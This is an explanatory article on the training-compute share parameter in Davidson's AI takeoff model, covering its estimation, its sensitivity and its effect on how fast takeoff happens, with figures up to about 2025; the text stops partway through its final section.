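# The share of world compute spent on the largest AI training run, in Tom Davidson's takeoff model

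## What the parameter is and where it enters the model

The Full Takeoff Model is an economic simulation of how fast artificial intelligence could go from automating a modest part of human mental work to automating all of it. Tom Davidson designed it for a study that the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy published in 2023. Epoch AI, the research institute that wrote the code, put the model online with inputs that anyone can change and announced it in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

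One of those inputs is the share of the world's computing capacity that goes to the largest AI training run, the long computation in which a developer fits a model to its data. This share is the number of FLOP (arithmetic operations by a computer) in the largest run divided by global compute, the number of FLOP that the world's chips could perform in a year of non-stop running. A run that occupied a fifth of the world's chips for three months would have a training share of 5%. In 2022 the real share was a tiny fraction of that, so the largest run could grow many times over without anyone making an extra chip.

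### The distance to cover

Davidson asks how many years separate AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks from AI that could readily automate 100% of them. A cognitive task is any work that a person could do remotely or that the brain does, including the part of a plumber's job spent working out what is wrong. Each task counts in proportion to what people earned doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that firms would find the necessary changes to their workflows profitable and could make them within a year. "Automate" also requires enough chips to run AI in place of everyone who does the task.

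The median takeoff across 10,000 simulations lasts about three years. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares such a takeoff to the side of Mount Everest, where no point is much higher than the one next to it but the slope is still far too steep to ski. A training share with a lot of room to rise can help make takeoff this fast.

Davidson first measures the gap in computation, then converts it into years. He assumes that, with 2020 algorithms, some very large amount of FLOP would have been enough to train AI that can do every cognitive task. Better algorithms reduce the FLOP needed. Effective compute is training FLOP multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since 2020, measured in 2020-FLOP. The effective FLOP gap is how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than AI that can do 20% of them.

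Davidson's best guess for the gap is 4 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), from 10^32 to 10^36 2020-FLOP, and he finds anything from 1 to 8 plausible. The evidence is thin and pulls both ways. The improvement from the language model GPT-2 to GPT-3 suggests to him a gap of about 5 orders of magnitude, while the relation between brain size and IQ suggests about 2. Takeoff time is then roughly the gap divided by the speed at which the largest training run grows in effective compute, and three factors make up that quantity:

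> effective compute in the largest run = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on FLOP for that run

The training share sits inside the last factor.

### From dollars to a share of the world's chips

Davidson built on Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report, usually called Bio Anchors, which forecast when developers would have enough effective compute to train AI that transforms the economy. Cotra projected spending on the largest training run directly in dollars. According to Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), her best guess was that this spending would grow 28% a year until it reached 1% of US GDP, and 3% a year after that.

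These percentages are instantaneous growth rates, which differ from yearly percentage increases. A quantity growing at an instantaneous rate g multiplies by e^g each year, so a rate of 40% means a yearly increase of 49% (e^0.4 ≈ 1.49). Instantaneous rates are convenient because they add when quantities multiply. If dollars grow as e^(at) and FLOP per dollar as e^(bt), their product grows as e^((a+b)t).

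In Bio Anchors, each of the three factors initially grows about 28% a year. These rates add up to 84% a year for effective compute, or 0.36 orders of magnitude (the rate divided by 2.3, the natural logarithm of ten). Once spending reaches 1% of US GDP, the sum falls to 59% a year, or 0.26 orders of magnitude. Davidson calculates that crossing a gap of 4 orders of magnitude would take 11 years at the faster rate and 15 at the slower one.

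A single figure for dollars runs together two quite different ways for a training run to get bigger. The world can make more chips, or one developer can get hold of more of the chips that the world makes. Davidson separates them:

> dollars on FLOP for the largest run = dollars on FLOP globally × training share

His reason is that he expects the supply of chips, rather than money, to become the limit once governments and large companies want AI badly enough. When Davidson was writing, someone who tried to spend $100 billion on AI chips would have failed, because Nvidia, which had most of that market, took in only about $10 billion a year from data centres. The buyer would have had to use chips much less suited to AI.

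Davidson interprets "dollars on FLOP globally" as the number of chips and "FLOP per dollar" as the quality of each chip, and he tries to exclude any rise in chip prices that strong demand would cause. He calls this part of the framework "conceptually confused" and wonders whether he should remove dollars from it. The training share mostly avoids this problem because it is a ratio of FLOP to FLOP and doesn't involve prices.

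The split changes the shape of the forecast. In Bio Anchors, the budget for the largest run rises steadily to around $200 billion and then almost levels off. In Davidson's version, it grows about 97% a year while the training share is rising, then about 22% a year when only the global supply of chips is growing. The 22% rate is a little below Cotra's starting rate and far above her final one, and Davidson lets it continue until the largest run costs about 1% of world GDP.

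### The two equations

The simulation itself needs one refinement, because a developer can train on chips from earlier years as well as on this year's. Davidson therefore keeps a running stock:

> global FLOP next year = global FLOP this year + world product × fraction of world product spent on FLOP × FLOP per dollar

> FLOP for the largest run = global FLOP × training share

World product is world GDP. The three terms after the plus sign give one year's production of chips, measured, like the stock, in the FLOP the chips could perform if they ran continuously for a year. The equation as printed in the report has no term for chips that wear out.

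A change in production affects the stock only gradually. Suppose the stock is 100 units and factories add 50 a year, so next year's stock would be 150. If production doubled overnight, next year's stock would be 200, only a third more. Doubling the training share, by contrast, would double the largest run at once. In his rougher calculations, Davidson ignores this lag and assumes the stock grows at the same rate as production, which is correct as long as production grows at a constant rate. When production growth speeds up, the stock grows more slowly than production. The simulation includes this lag, which makes takeoff slightly slower.

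The growth rate of compute in the largest training run is the sum of the growth rates of global spending on FLOP, FLOP per dollar, and the training share, which contributes only while it is still rising. Davidson puts growth in spending at about 22% once investment takes off. Of this, 3 percentage points come from ordinary growth in world product and 19 from a rising fraction of world product going to chips.

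The equations do not separate FLOP for AI from other FLOP, which Davidson counts as a weakness. The second equation therefore does not distinguish between a developer raising its share by taking over chips that already run AI, which is fairly easy, and raising it by using chips designed for other purposes, which may hardly be possible.

The size of the largest run then determines how much work AI can do. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the core of the simulation is three production functions, formulas that turn inputs into output: one for goods and services, one for hardware research and one for software research. Each takes in capital, labour, effective compute, a level of automation and a measure of general productivity. At every step, the program computes the effective compute in the largest run and uses it to determine which tasks AI can perform. It then computes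 the resulting growth in world product and improvements in chips and algorithms. These feed into the next step, and growth accelerates as AI takes over more tasks.

More chips allow a larger training run and also let the world run more copies of the resulting AI, whereas a higher training share only allows a larger training run. Automation speeds up the growth of software, hardware and world product in this loop, but not the growth of the training share. The user sets that growth rate as an assumption, and the rest of the simulation affects only when the faster rate begins.

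### Wake-up

It begins at what Davidson calls "wake-up", when major actors (governments of powerful nations, leaders of large technology companies and militaries) grasp what advanced AI is worth. He expects such a moment because he believes that AI well short of full automation could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to the world economy, and investment was far below that. When he wrote, the market for AI chips was probably around $20 billion a year, and he estimated that annual investment in AI hardware and software was 2 to 4 orders of magnitude smaller than the potential gains. He grants that governments and investors already knew AI mattered, but their spending suggested that they did not expect gains that large. He thinks they would be convinced at the latest when the trillions arrived, and probably well before, by impressive demonstrations.

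In the best-guess settings, wake-up happens when AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, measured by their value in 2020. Davidson estimates that 1% of tasks represents about $500 billion a year in wages, so the threshold is about $3 trillion a year. The model calculates the year of wake-up in each simulation rather than taking it as an input, and wake-up comes later in simulations where AI is harder to train.

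Several growth rates change at wake-up. Growth in human investment rises from about 4% a year to 17% for hardware research, and from 20% to 25% for software research. Chip production also speeds up, but the training share's growth rate rises the most. In the version the report describes, the share climbs during the 2020s because spending on the largest run outpaces the growth of the world's chip stock. It stays flat from 2030 until wake-up, then grows about threefold a year until it reaches a ceiling, where it stays.

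This is a crude picture of how people invest, as Davidson acknowledges. Open Philanthropy's summary lists the "hacky assumptions" about investment among the framework's main limitations. No firm in the simulation weighs the cost of a training run against the profit it might bring. Davidson suggests that money could come from AI companies reinvesting their revenue or from outsiders drawn in by demonstrations, but he models neither in detail. Wake-up happens all at once at 6%, with no partial response at 5.9%. If developers scaled up rapidly because of what they expect AI to do later, the simulation could represent this only through a higher growth rate before wake-up.

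The wake-up threshold is also below the 20% automation at which takeoff starts. In Davidson's curve from effective compute to automation, going from about 1% of tasks to 20% takes half as many orders of magnitude of effective compute as going from 20% to 100%. If the gap from 20% to 100% is 4 orders of magnitude, wake-up falls somewhere in the 2 orders of magnitude before takeoff starts. The share is already rising fast when takeoff starts. Growth in the share before that point makes takeoff start sooner but doesn't shorten it, because the length of takeoff depends on how much of the rise is left.

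### Fast growth that has to stop

The other ways of enlarging a training run are slow because they require making or discovering something. Davidson found estimates that a new chip factory takes two to five years to build, and his central guess is that even a world trying hard would need about three years to double its chip output. Raising the training share only requires that chips go to one user instead of many. Davidson imagines a single large actor making a deal with Nvidia or with TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced chips, for most of a year's output, and training a model with 100 times the compute of any before it.

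In practice, the share must stay well below 100%, because the rest of the economy needs chips and AI developers need them to run the models they have already trained. Davidson sets the ceiling at about 10%. The room for a one-time scale-up is the number of orders of magnitude between the current share and the ceiling, so a share of 0.1% leaves two and a share of 1% leaves one.

The model also caps spending on chips as a fraction of world product, but the simulations typically reach full automation before spending reaches that cap. The training share usually reaches its cap much sooner, within a few years of wake-up. After that, the FLOP used in the largest run can grow only as fast as the world's stock of chips.

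## How Davidson estimated the starting value, the growth rates and the ceiling

Davidson needed four numbers for the training share: its level in 2022, its growth before wake-up, its growth after wake-up and its ceiling. In the *Takeoff speeds report* he calls the figures in this part of his work "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data", and says that one significant figure would suit them better than the two he gives. He still derives each guess, in steps short enough to check.

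### The share in 2022

The denominator, how much computing the world's chips could do, was the hard part to estimate. Open Philanthropy contracted Drew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, who spent about ten hours on it. Lohn worked from the chips that factories produce in a single year, and Davidson then assumed that the world's stock was twice a year's production.

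The answer depends heavily on which chips one counts. Developers train large AI models mostly on GPUs (graphics processing units), which can be discrete (a separate component) or integrated (part of a device such as a laptop). Phones and many other devices run on CPUs, general-purpose processors that are each much weaker than a GPU but are found in huge numbers.

For the numerator, Davidson used the largest publicly known training run as of July 2022. He believed this was Google's language model PaLM, at about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Dividing that by each of the three totals gives the following shares, with the room each leaves below a 10% ceiling.

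| Chips counted | Global compute (FLOP per year) | PaLM's share | Room below 10% (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete GPUs | 2 × 10^28 | 0.01% | 3.0 |
| Discrete and integrated GPUs | 4 × 10^28 | 0.005% | 3.3 |
| GPUs and CPUs, including those in phones | 2 × 10^29 | 0.001% | 4.0 |

Elsewhere, Davidson estimates that the largest run used 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which would raise the first estimate of the share to 0.015%. The plausible range for 2022 is therefore about 0.001% to 0.015%.

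Davidson puts the speed of Nvidia's A100, a leading AI chip of the time, at about 10^14 FLOP per second. At that speed, Lohn's total for discrete GPUs equals the output of about 6 million A100s running all year, and PaLM's training compute equals the output of about 630.

Doubling a year's production to estimate the stock is crude but reasonable. If chips never wear out, as in the model's equation, the stock settles at twice annual production when production grows 50% a year. Davidson assumes growth of about 60% a year for 2012 to 2018, which would make the stock 1.7 times annual production. Any error from this doubling is small compared with the uncertainty in Lohn's totals, which Davidson thinks "could easily be wrong by an OOM", meaning a factor of ten.

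### The ceiling

A run that took 30% of the world's compute for four months would reach the 10% ceiling. Davidson argues for this ceiling informally. He finds even 10% "somewhat aggressive", but he expects developers to have good economic reasons to pool their chips in very large runs. He also expects significant use of online learning, in which a model goes on training while people use it. Presumably some of the chips that serve users would then count towards training too.

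Davidson lets the world's spending on FLOP rise to 10% of world product, so a training run at the ceiling, using a tenth of the world's compute, would cost 1% of world product, or about $1 trillion when he was writing. Bio Anchors caps spending on a run at about a quarter of that. Davidson defends his higher figure by arguing that AI would already be generating tens of trillions of dollars a year when such a run took place. A footnote in his report puts the cost at 3% of world product, based on total spending of 30%, which is apparently left over from an earlier draft.

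Davidson estimated that, in 2022, the largest training run could grow by 3 to 4 orders of magnitude before reaching the ceiling of ten per cent. Ten per cent of Lohn's lowest total is 2 × 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the compute used to train PaLM, and ten per cent of his highest is 2 × 10^28 FLOP, ten thousand times PaLM's.

### The rise to 2030

Davidson expected much of this room to disappear before wake-up. He put the cost of PaLM at about $10 million and guessed that the largest run of 2030 would cost about $4 billion, 400 times as much. He expected the world's compute to grow about fivefold over the same period, so the share would rise 80-fold, or 1.9 orders of magnitude, to between 0.08% and 0.8%. That would leave between 1 and 2 orders of magnitude of room. An 80-fold rise over eight years is an instantaneous growth rate of about 55% a year.

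The fivefold growth in global compute refers to dollars spent on discrete GPUs, as Davidson explains in a footnote. The 400-fold figure is also in dollars. Improvements in FLOP per dollar affect both equally and cancel out in the ratio, so the calculation works. Describing the fivefold figure as growth in compute is misleading, though, because FLOP per dollar had recently been growing about 25% a year, which by itself would multiply compute by seven in eight years.

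The 400-fold increase amounts to growth of 75% a year, compared with 28% a year in Bio Anchors. Davidson's rate is higher because he took his 2030 spending level from Bio Anchors but his starting point from PaLM, which cost less than the Bio Anchors growth rate would imply for 2022. Counting back from $4 billion at 28% a year gives about $430 million for that year. Davidson therefore assumes that developers' spending would catch up with the Bio Anchors projection over the decade.

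Spending on the largest training runs had recently grown faster than Davidson forecast. A slide deck about the framework, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, uses Epoch's data to estimate growth of about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year over the previous decade, while Davidson's 400-fold rise works out at 0.33 a year. The deck assumes a similar 0.3 a year during takeoff and mentions limits on budgets and on the number of AI chips as reasons why spending might slow. Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, writes that much recent progress had come from devoting a larger fraction of chips to training, which "can only go on for so long".

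Davidson provisionally assumes that developers stop raising the share from 2030 until wake-up, and gives no reason why they would stop that year.

### How much room is left for takeoff

Davidson's estimate of the room left when takeoff starts depends on whether AI reaches 20% automation before or after 2030. If the trends in Bio Anchors continued, a $1 billion training run in 2030 would use about 2 × 10^29 2020-FLOP. Someone who thinks 20% automation requires less than this should expect takeoff to start before 2030, with 1 to 3 orders of magnitude of room, while someone who thinks it requires more should expect a later start, with 1 to 2 orders of magnitude.

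Davidson's best guess for 20% automation is 10^32 2020-FLOP, which is 500 times the threshold, so the range that fits his main forecast is 1 to 2. But his summary at the start of the section gives 1 to 3, and his summary at the end gives 1 to 4, "more likely towards the lower end". These wider ranges make sense if they allow for an early takeoff, when the share would have had less time to rise.

The simulation uses a value near the bottom of all these ranges. According to a footnote in the *Takeoff speeds report*, the median room for growth in 2030 is about 1 order of magnitude, because the report takes Lohn's total for discrete GPUs as the median. This is consistent with a share of 0.01% rising 80-fold to 0.8%, which is 1.1 orders of magnitude below the ceiling. In the published summary of the work, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) also attributes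 1 of the 4 orders of magnitude in his worked example to the training share.

### Growth after wake-up

To estimate the growth rate after wake-up, Davidson starts with the boom of 2012 to 2018. Citing OpenAI, he calculates that training compute grew 300,000-fold in those six years, a rate of 210% a year. He subtracts 30 percentage points for the growth that came from cheaper computing and another 30 for the growth that came from higher spending on chips worldwide. That leaves 150% a year for the fraction of AI chips used in a training run. At that rate, the share grows tenfold every 18 months. Over the six years it would have risen by nearly 4 orders of magnitude, about as much as it could still rise in 2022 before reaching the ceiling.

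He doubted that developers could repeat this. A very large run has to divide its work efficiently among many chips operating in parallel, and he expected the engineering to be much harder than in the past. He did not know how long these problems would take to solve. Manufacturers might also have to switch production from other chips to AI chips, which he guessed would be easier for discrete GPUs than for CPUs. He settled on growth by a factor of ten every two years, or about 110% a year.

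The result depends heavily on the period chosen. Davidson left a note in his draft about repeating the calculation with data for a longer period, and the slide deck contains figures that make this possible. Over the previous decade, compute in the largest runs grew 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, of which 0.1 came from cheaper computing. The remaining 0.5 is a rate of 115% a year. Subtracting the same 30 points for higher spending on chips worldwide leaves about 85%. Davidson's 110%, which he reached by cautiously reducing 150%, is an acceleration from that rate.

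Davidson thinks it conceivable that the growth rate could be anywhere from tenfold every four years to a hundredfold in one year. The table converts the rates in his documents into more familiar terms.

| Growth rate of the share | Multiplication each year | Years to gain a factor of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 55% (low end of the range) | 1.7 | 4.2 |
| 75% (section summaries) | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| 110% (derivation) | 3.0 | 2.1 |
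| 150% (2012 to 2018) | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 450% (high end of the range) | 90 | 0.5 |

At the low end, wake-up would restart the share's growth after its pause, but only at the rate from before 2030. The high end corresponds to the giant deal with Nvidia or TSMC that Davidson imagines.

### 75% or 110%

Davidson gives two conflicting central estimates of the share's growth rate. His derivation ends at about 110%, but the summaries at the start and end of the same section give about 75%. He uses the lower number to get 97% growth in spending on the largest run, adding 22% for growth in the world's chip supply. With 110%, the total would be 132%.

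Davidson gives both versions in one sentence of the published summary, writing that the share will increase "by ~3X per year (growth rate of 72%)". A continuous growth rate of 72% roughly doubles a quantity each year, while tripling it takes 110%. The most likely explanation is an incomplete revision, since the full report still contains several reminders marked "TODO".

The worked example in the summary uses the lower rate. In it, effective compute in the largest run grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year while the share is rising and by about 0.4 afterwards. The rising share therefore adds 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, which is a growth rate of about 70%. A rate of 110% would add almost 0.5.

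Which rate the simulation uses is less clear. Davidson says that the fraction of world GDP spent on the largest run grows about threefold a year in the simulation while the share is rising. That fraction also grows because the world spends more of its income on chips, which adds 19 percentage points to the fraction's growth rate. The fraction would grow 2.6-fold a year if the share grew at 75%, and 3.6-fold if it grew at 110%. Threefold is about halfway between them.

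If the share starts 1 order of magnitude below its ceiling, it would get there in about three years at the lower rate and two at the higher one. Davidson's own range is much wider, from about six months to more than four years.

### Which chips count

Davidson does not count the same chips in every estimate, which matters because the model does not separate AI chips from other chips. He calculates the starting share with three different totals, takes the fivefold growth to 2030 from discrete GPUs, and bases the 150% precedent on AI chips alone.

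The distinction may matter less than expected for the starting share. Davidson puts the AI chip market at about $20 billion a year and the price of a leading chip at around $10,000, which implies sales of roughly 2 million chips a year. If the stock is twice that and each chip performs 10^14 FLOP per second, the total is about 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP a year. That is roughly two-thirds of Lohn's total for discrete GPUs, and PaLM's training run would be 0.016% of it.

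The forecast for 2030 also holds up fairly well. Davidson cites extrapolations in which the AI chip market grows 15-fold by 2030. If spending on the largest run rose 400-fold, its share of AI chips would rise 27-fold, to about 0.4%. This would leave room for a further 1.4 orders of magnitude of growth, slightly more than the 1.1 for discrete GPUs.

The missing distinction matters most for the ceiling. Ten per cent of all chips, including those in phones, is 2 × 10^28 FLOP, exactly Lohn's total for every discrete GPU in the world. Phone processors are poorly suited to training large models. To use the full 4 orders of magnitude of room in 2022, a developer would have needed all the world's discrete GPUs for a year, or chipmakers would have had to convert factories on a large scale. Davidson made the cut from 150% to 110% to allow for the difficulty of such a conversion, but he did not estimate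 how long it would take.

A tenfold error in Lohn's total for discrete GPUs would matter more than any of these choices. If the true figure for 2022 was 2 × 10^27 FLOP, PaLM's share was already 0.1%, which left room for only 2 orders of magnitude of growth. An 80-fold rise by 2030 would use up nearly all of that room before any wake-up. If the true figure was 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 2 orders of magnitude would still remain in 2030. The simulation's median of about 1 order of magnitude is midway between these two cases.

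## How much takeoff speed depends on the share

### Crossing the gap without help from AI

If the share has room to rise by another factor of ten, takeoff is about three years shorter, as long as AI does nothing to speed up its own development. This estimate uses Davidson's growth rates, but he did not make the calculation himself. If global spending on chips grows 22% a year, FLOP per dollar 25% and algorithmic efficiency 31%, together they raise the effective compute of the largest run by 78% a year, or 0.34 orders of magnitude. At that pace, effective compute takes about three years to grow tenfold, and a tenfold rise in the share can replace that growth.

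The 25% is the recent growth rate of FLOP per dollar. The *Takeoff speeds report* forecasts much faster growth eventually, because each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research seems to have doubled FLOP per dollar about five times. If cumulative spending grew 17% a year, FLOP per dollar would grow 88%. But when annual spending switches from 5% growth to 17%, cumulative spending takes about eight years to start growing faster than 10% a year. A constant 25% is therefore reasonable for the first years of a crossing but too low for the end of a long one.

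Davidson's best guess for the gap is 4 orders of magnitude. If the share never changes, crossing that gap takes 11.8 years. If the share can still rise by 1 order of magnitude, the other factors have to cover only 3, and the crossing takes 8.9 years. The result is the same whether the share grows at 75% or 110% a year, because at either rate it reaches its ceiling long before the crossing ends. In Open Philanthropy's summary, Davidson gets about 8 years for this case because he assumes the other factors grow by about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year.

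The growth rate matters much more if the gap is small and the room is large. The table shows a case where both are 2 orders of magnitude.

| Growth rate of the share | Years to cross the gap | Rise in the share by then (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (fixed share) | 5.9 | 0 |
| 55% | 3.5 | 0.8 |
| 75% | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 110% | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 450% | 0.9 | 1.7 |

Even at 450%, AI crosses the gap before the share has used up its room, so the ceiling has no effect. Both cases follow from one formula, with every quantity in orders of magnitude:

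> crossing time = the longer of gap ÷ (growth of other factors + growth of share) and (gap − room) ÷ growth of other factors

The ceiling on the share determines the crossing time when the room, as a fraction of the gap, is less than the share's contribution to total growth. That contribution is 49% if the share grows at 75% and 59% if it grows at 110%. As a rule of thumb, the crossing time depends on the amount of room if the room is less than half the gap, and on the share's growth rate otherwise. Davidson's central values are 1 order of magnitude of room and a gap of 4, which puts the room well below half the gap, so the share's growth rate doesn't affect the crossing time.

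### Room that disappears before takeoff

These examples assume that the share still has all its room to grow when AI can automate 20% of cognitive tasks. In the simulation, though, the share starts rising at wake-up, so it has less room left by then.

Suppose wake-up comes 1 order of magnitude of effective compute before takeoff starts, the gap is 4 orders of magnitude, and the share has 1 order of magnitude of room to grow at wake-up. Full automation then comes 11.8 years after wake-up for any growth rate in the share from 55% to 450%. Takeoff lasts 10.3 years if the share grows at 75%, 10.6 years at 110% and 11.4 years at 450%. Faster growth makes takeoff slightly longer in this case because takeoff starts earlier but ends at the same time. If the share jumped to its ceiling at wake-up, takeoff would last as long as with a fixed share.

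This matters less when the gap is small, because the distance from wake-up to the start of takeoff shrinks along with the gap.

### What automation adds

The *Takeoff speeds report* compares simulations in which AI speeds up research and the economy with ones in which it does not. Its labels "short", "medium" and "long" refer to AI timelines, and "aggressive" inputs are those that favour a fast takeoff.

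| Scenario | Takeoff with automation (years) | Takeoff without automation (years) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, best guess | 3.7 | 16.5 | 4.5 |
| Medium, best guess | 5.0 | 14.0 | 2.8 |
| Long, best guess | 15.7 | 63.6 | 4.1 |
| Medium, aggressive | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| Medium, conservative | 27.0 | 46.5 | 1.7 |

Davidson concludes that automation makes the crossing about 2.5 times faster. This is roughly the average if you include his figures for automating research tasks alone, which give ratios from 1.5 to 3.2. Open Philanthropy's summary gives about 12 years for the medium case without automation, rather than 14. Both figures are longer than the 8 or 9 years from simple arithmetic because the simulation includes bottlenecks that the arithmetic leaves out.

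Without automation, the short scenario surprisingly has a longer takeoff than the medium one, probably because takeoff ends only when there are enough chips to run AI in place of every worker. If AI is easy to train, the world may have a model that can do every task long before it has the chips to run enough copies. A higher training share doesn't relieve that shortage. The figures for research tasks fit this explanation. Research employs far fewer people than the whole economy, and takeoff for research tasks takes only 8.8 years in the short scenario without automation.

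In the aggressive scenario, takeoff lasts less than a year even without automation. Human investment alone must account for that speed, and a fast-rising share probably explains much of it.

Automation also makes the share's growth rate matter when the ceiling limits the share. In Davidson's simplified equations, AI's contribution to the growth of software research is the fraction of tasks it performs multiplied by the growth rate of the effective compute it runs on, which he takes to be about 100% a year. Once AI performs a quarter of the tasks, it adds 25 percentage points a year, as much as he expects from rising human investment. Allowing for bottlenecks, he guesses that AI must perform closer to 35% of tasks to match human investment. For spending on chips, he puts the threshold at about 45% before bottlenecks, because physical capital, which AI does not replace, matters more there.

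A larger training run brings these crossovers closer. Suppose, for illustration, that automation triples the growth of the other factors once AI has crossed the first 1.5 orders of magnitude of a 4-order gap. With a fixed share, takeoff lasts 6.9 years. If the share has room to grow by 1 order of magnitude, takeoff lasts 4.5 years when the share grows at 75% and 4.2 years when it grows at 110%. The two rates gave the same answer without automation, but here the faster one shortens takeoff by about three months because AI starts speeding up research that much sooner.

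The rise in the share also saves more of the total than before, at least 35% instead of 25%, because the share rises at the beginning of the crossing, when progress is slow because AI isn't yet doing much research. The real simulation changes speed gradually, so these numbers show the direction of the effect but only its approximate size.

### The sensitivity analysis

Epoch AI analyzed which inputs matter most and published the analysis on the model's website, where Epoch calls it "superficial". Epoch moved one input at a time from its conservative to its aggressive value and held the others fixed. Davidson uses the results to rank the seven most important inputs for takeoff speed.

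The effective compute needed to train AGI (artificial general intelligence, here AI that can readily perform all cognitive tasks) ranks first, and the effective FLOP gap ranks second. The next two are the penalty for having more researchers work in parallel and the returns to software research. The last three concern automation: how much easier AI research is to automate than the rest of the economy, how badly the remaining human tasks hold research back, and how far a longer thinking time can make up for a smaller training run.

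Neither the share's growth rate nor its ceiling is among the seven inputs ranked in Open Philanthropy's summary, so the share's growth ranks eighth or lower. The summary gives no takeoff lengths or AGI dates for low, central and high values of the share's growth, so this ranking can't be converted into a number of years.

A low rank is unsurprising, because the share's growth rate matters least when the gap is large and the share has little room to grow. With the other inputs at their best-guess values, the gap is 4 orders of magnitude and the share can grow by only about 1. Changing one input at a time doesn't show what happens when the gap is small and the share has a lot of room to grow.

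The top-ranked input, the compute needed to train AGI, also affects takeoff speed partly through the share. If AGI takes less compute to train, takeoff starts earlier, when the largest run uses a smaller fraction of the world's chips and so has more room to grow. Some of the effect that the analysis attributes to training requirements therefore comes from this room to grow.

### The Monte Carlo results

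The 10,000 simulations vary all the inputs together in a Monte Carlo analysis, which draws a random value for each input and records the spread of outcomes. For most inputs, half the draws fall between the conservative value and the best guess, and half between the best guess and the aggressive value. Epoch also ran a version with lower training requirements for AGI, with a median of about 10^31 2020-FLOP instead of 10^36.

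| Training requirements | Takeoff, 10th percentile (years) | Takeoff, median (years) | Takeoff, 90th percentile (years) | Median year of full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 0.8 | 2.9 | 12.5 | 2043 |
| Lower requirements | 0.5 | 1.7 | 6.1 | 2033 |

In the main version, takeoff lasts less than a year in between 10% and 20% of the simulations that reach full automation by 2100. With lower requirements, the figure is between 20% and 50%. Davidson gives two main causes for these very fast takeoffs. One is a small gap combined with a lot of room to raise the share, so that higher spending on a single run covers most of the gap. The other is that AI may already do much of the research on chips and algorithms when takeoff starts. He doesn't say how many of the fast cases each cause explains.

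The spread of results cannot settle that question either, because the program does not draw the inputs independently. Fast growth in one kind of AI investment tends to come with fast growth in the others, and low training requirements tend to come with a small gap and fast growth in investment. So in the simulations where the share has the most influence, several other inputs also favour a fast takeoff.

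The program also discards draws which imply that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research on AI software and hardware. This lowers the median gap from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude. By the earlier arithmetic, if AI did no research, crossing the smaller gap would take 9.7 years with no room for the share to grow and 6.8 years with 1 order of magnitude of room. The share's growth would then cover 30% of the gap instead of 25%, which is still in the range where the room matters and the growth rate does not.

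Davidson personally thinks a takeoff of under a year is about 10 percentage points more likely than it is in the simulations. This is mostly because he thinks AI's abilities could jump suddenly, which the simulations don't include, and not because of the share. Such a jump could take AI across even a large gap.

### A hundredfold jump in one training run

Davidson thinks a rising share could produce an extremely fast takeoff if the gap is 2 orders of magnitude or less, the share has room to grow by at least 2 orders of magnitude, and it rises quickly. A giant deal with Nvidia or TSMC could then lead to a training run a hundred times larger, taking AI from a fifth of cognitive tasks to nearly all of them in one step. People often call this an overhang, because the chips needed for the jump already exist or soon will, and the jump hasn't happened only because they are divided among many users.

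The purchase is consistent with Davidson's ceiling, because 60% of a year's chip output would be 30% of the world's chips, and running those for four months would provide 10% of a year's global compute.

The condition on the starting share is harder to meet. A hundredfold jump that ends at 10% must start at 0.1%, and Davidson's forecast for discrete GPUs has the share passing that level around 2026. By 2030 the share would be 0.8%, leaving room for only about a twelvefold jump. A hundredfold jump therefore requires takeoff to begin unusually early or the share to grow more slowly than he expected.

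These conditions are more likely to occur together than separately. If AGI takes relatively little compute to train, takeoff starts early and the gap is probably small. Davidson's best guess for the gap falls to 2 or 3 orders of magnitude if AGI requires only 10^30 2020-FLOP.

Davidson points out the "counter-intuitive implication" that developers could rule out the jump by scaling up training runs before AI becomes very capable, leaving no room for it when takeoff starts. A slower takeoff would give people more time to notice evidence of danger and to do safety research on systems that resemble the dangerous ones. It would also give AI progress more time to spread, making it less likely that one actor gains a decisive advantage over everyone else.

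In the arithmetic with constant growth rates, this strategy has no downside. Raising the share by 1 order of magnitude before takeoff brings the start forward by three years. It doesn't change when takeoff ends with AGI, provided that the share would have reached its ceiling by then anyway. The world therefore gets three more years with AI that can automate a fifth of its cognitive work.

Davidson objects in a footnote that larger runs might themselves cause wake-up. AGI could then arrive many years earlier, leaving less time for safety work, movement building and other preparations, so he does not conclude that developers should scale up now. In the simulation, a larger run brings AI to the 6% threshold sooner, and investment in chips and research then speeds up. The growth rates that the arithmetic holds constant would rise, and takeoff would both start and end earlier.

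Some of this would happen even if wake-up came no earlier. If AI can automate a fifth of cognitive tasks three years sooner, it has three more years to speed up research. Davidson finds the same trade-off when he varies the size of the gap. For a given AGI training requirement, a slower takeoff brings AGI sooner because the weaker systems help to build it. Raising the share early would therefore leave less time before takeoff and more time during it. That trade is good only if a year of safety work on highly capable systems is sufficiently more valuable than a year of work done before they exist.

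## What happened to the share between 2023 and 2026

The largest training run with a public compute estimate is that of Grok 4, a language model xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, around 200 times as much as PaLM. That is roughly 0.1% of what the world's AI chips could do in a year, about twice the share that Davidson's path implied for that date.

### Dividing the run by the world's chips

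The world's AI chips are usually counted in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. At full speed, an H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, or 3.1 × 10^22 a year. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running by then if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. Chipmakers had also sold about 12 million by the middle of 2025, so that figure fits Grok 4's date best.

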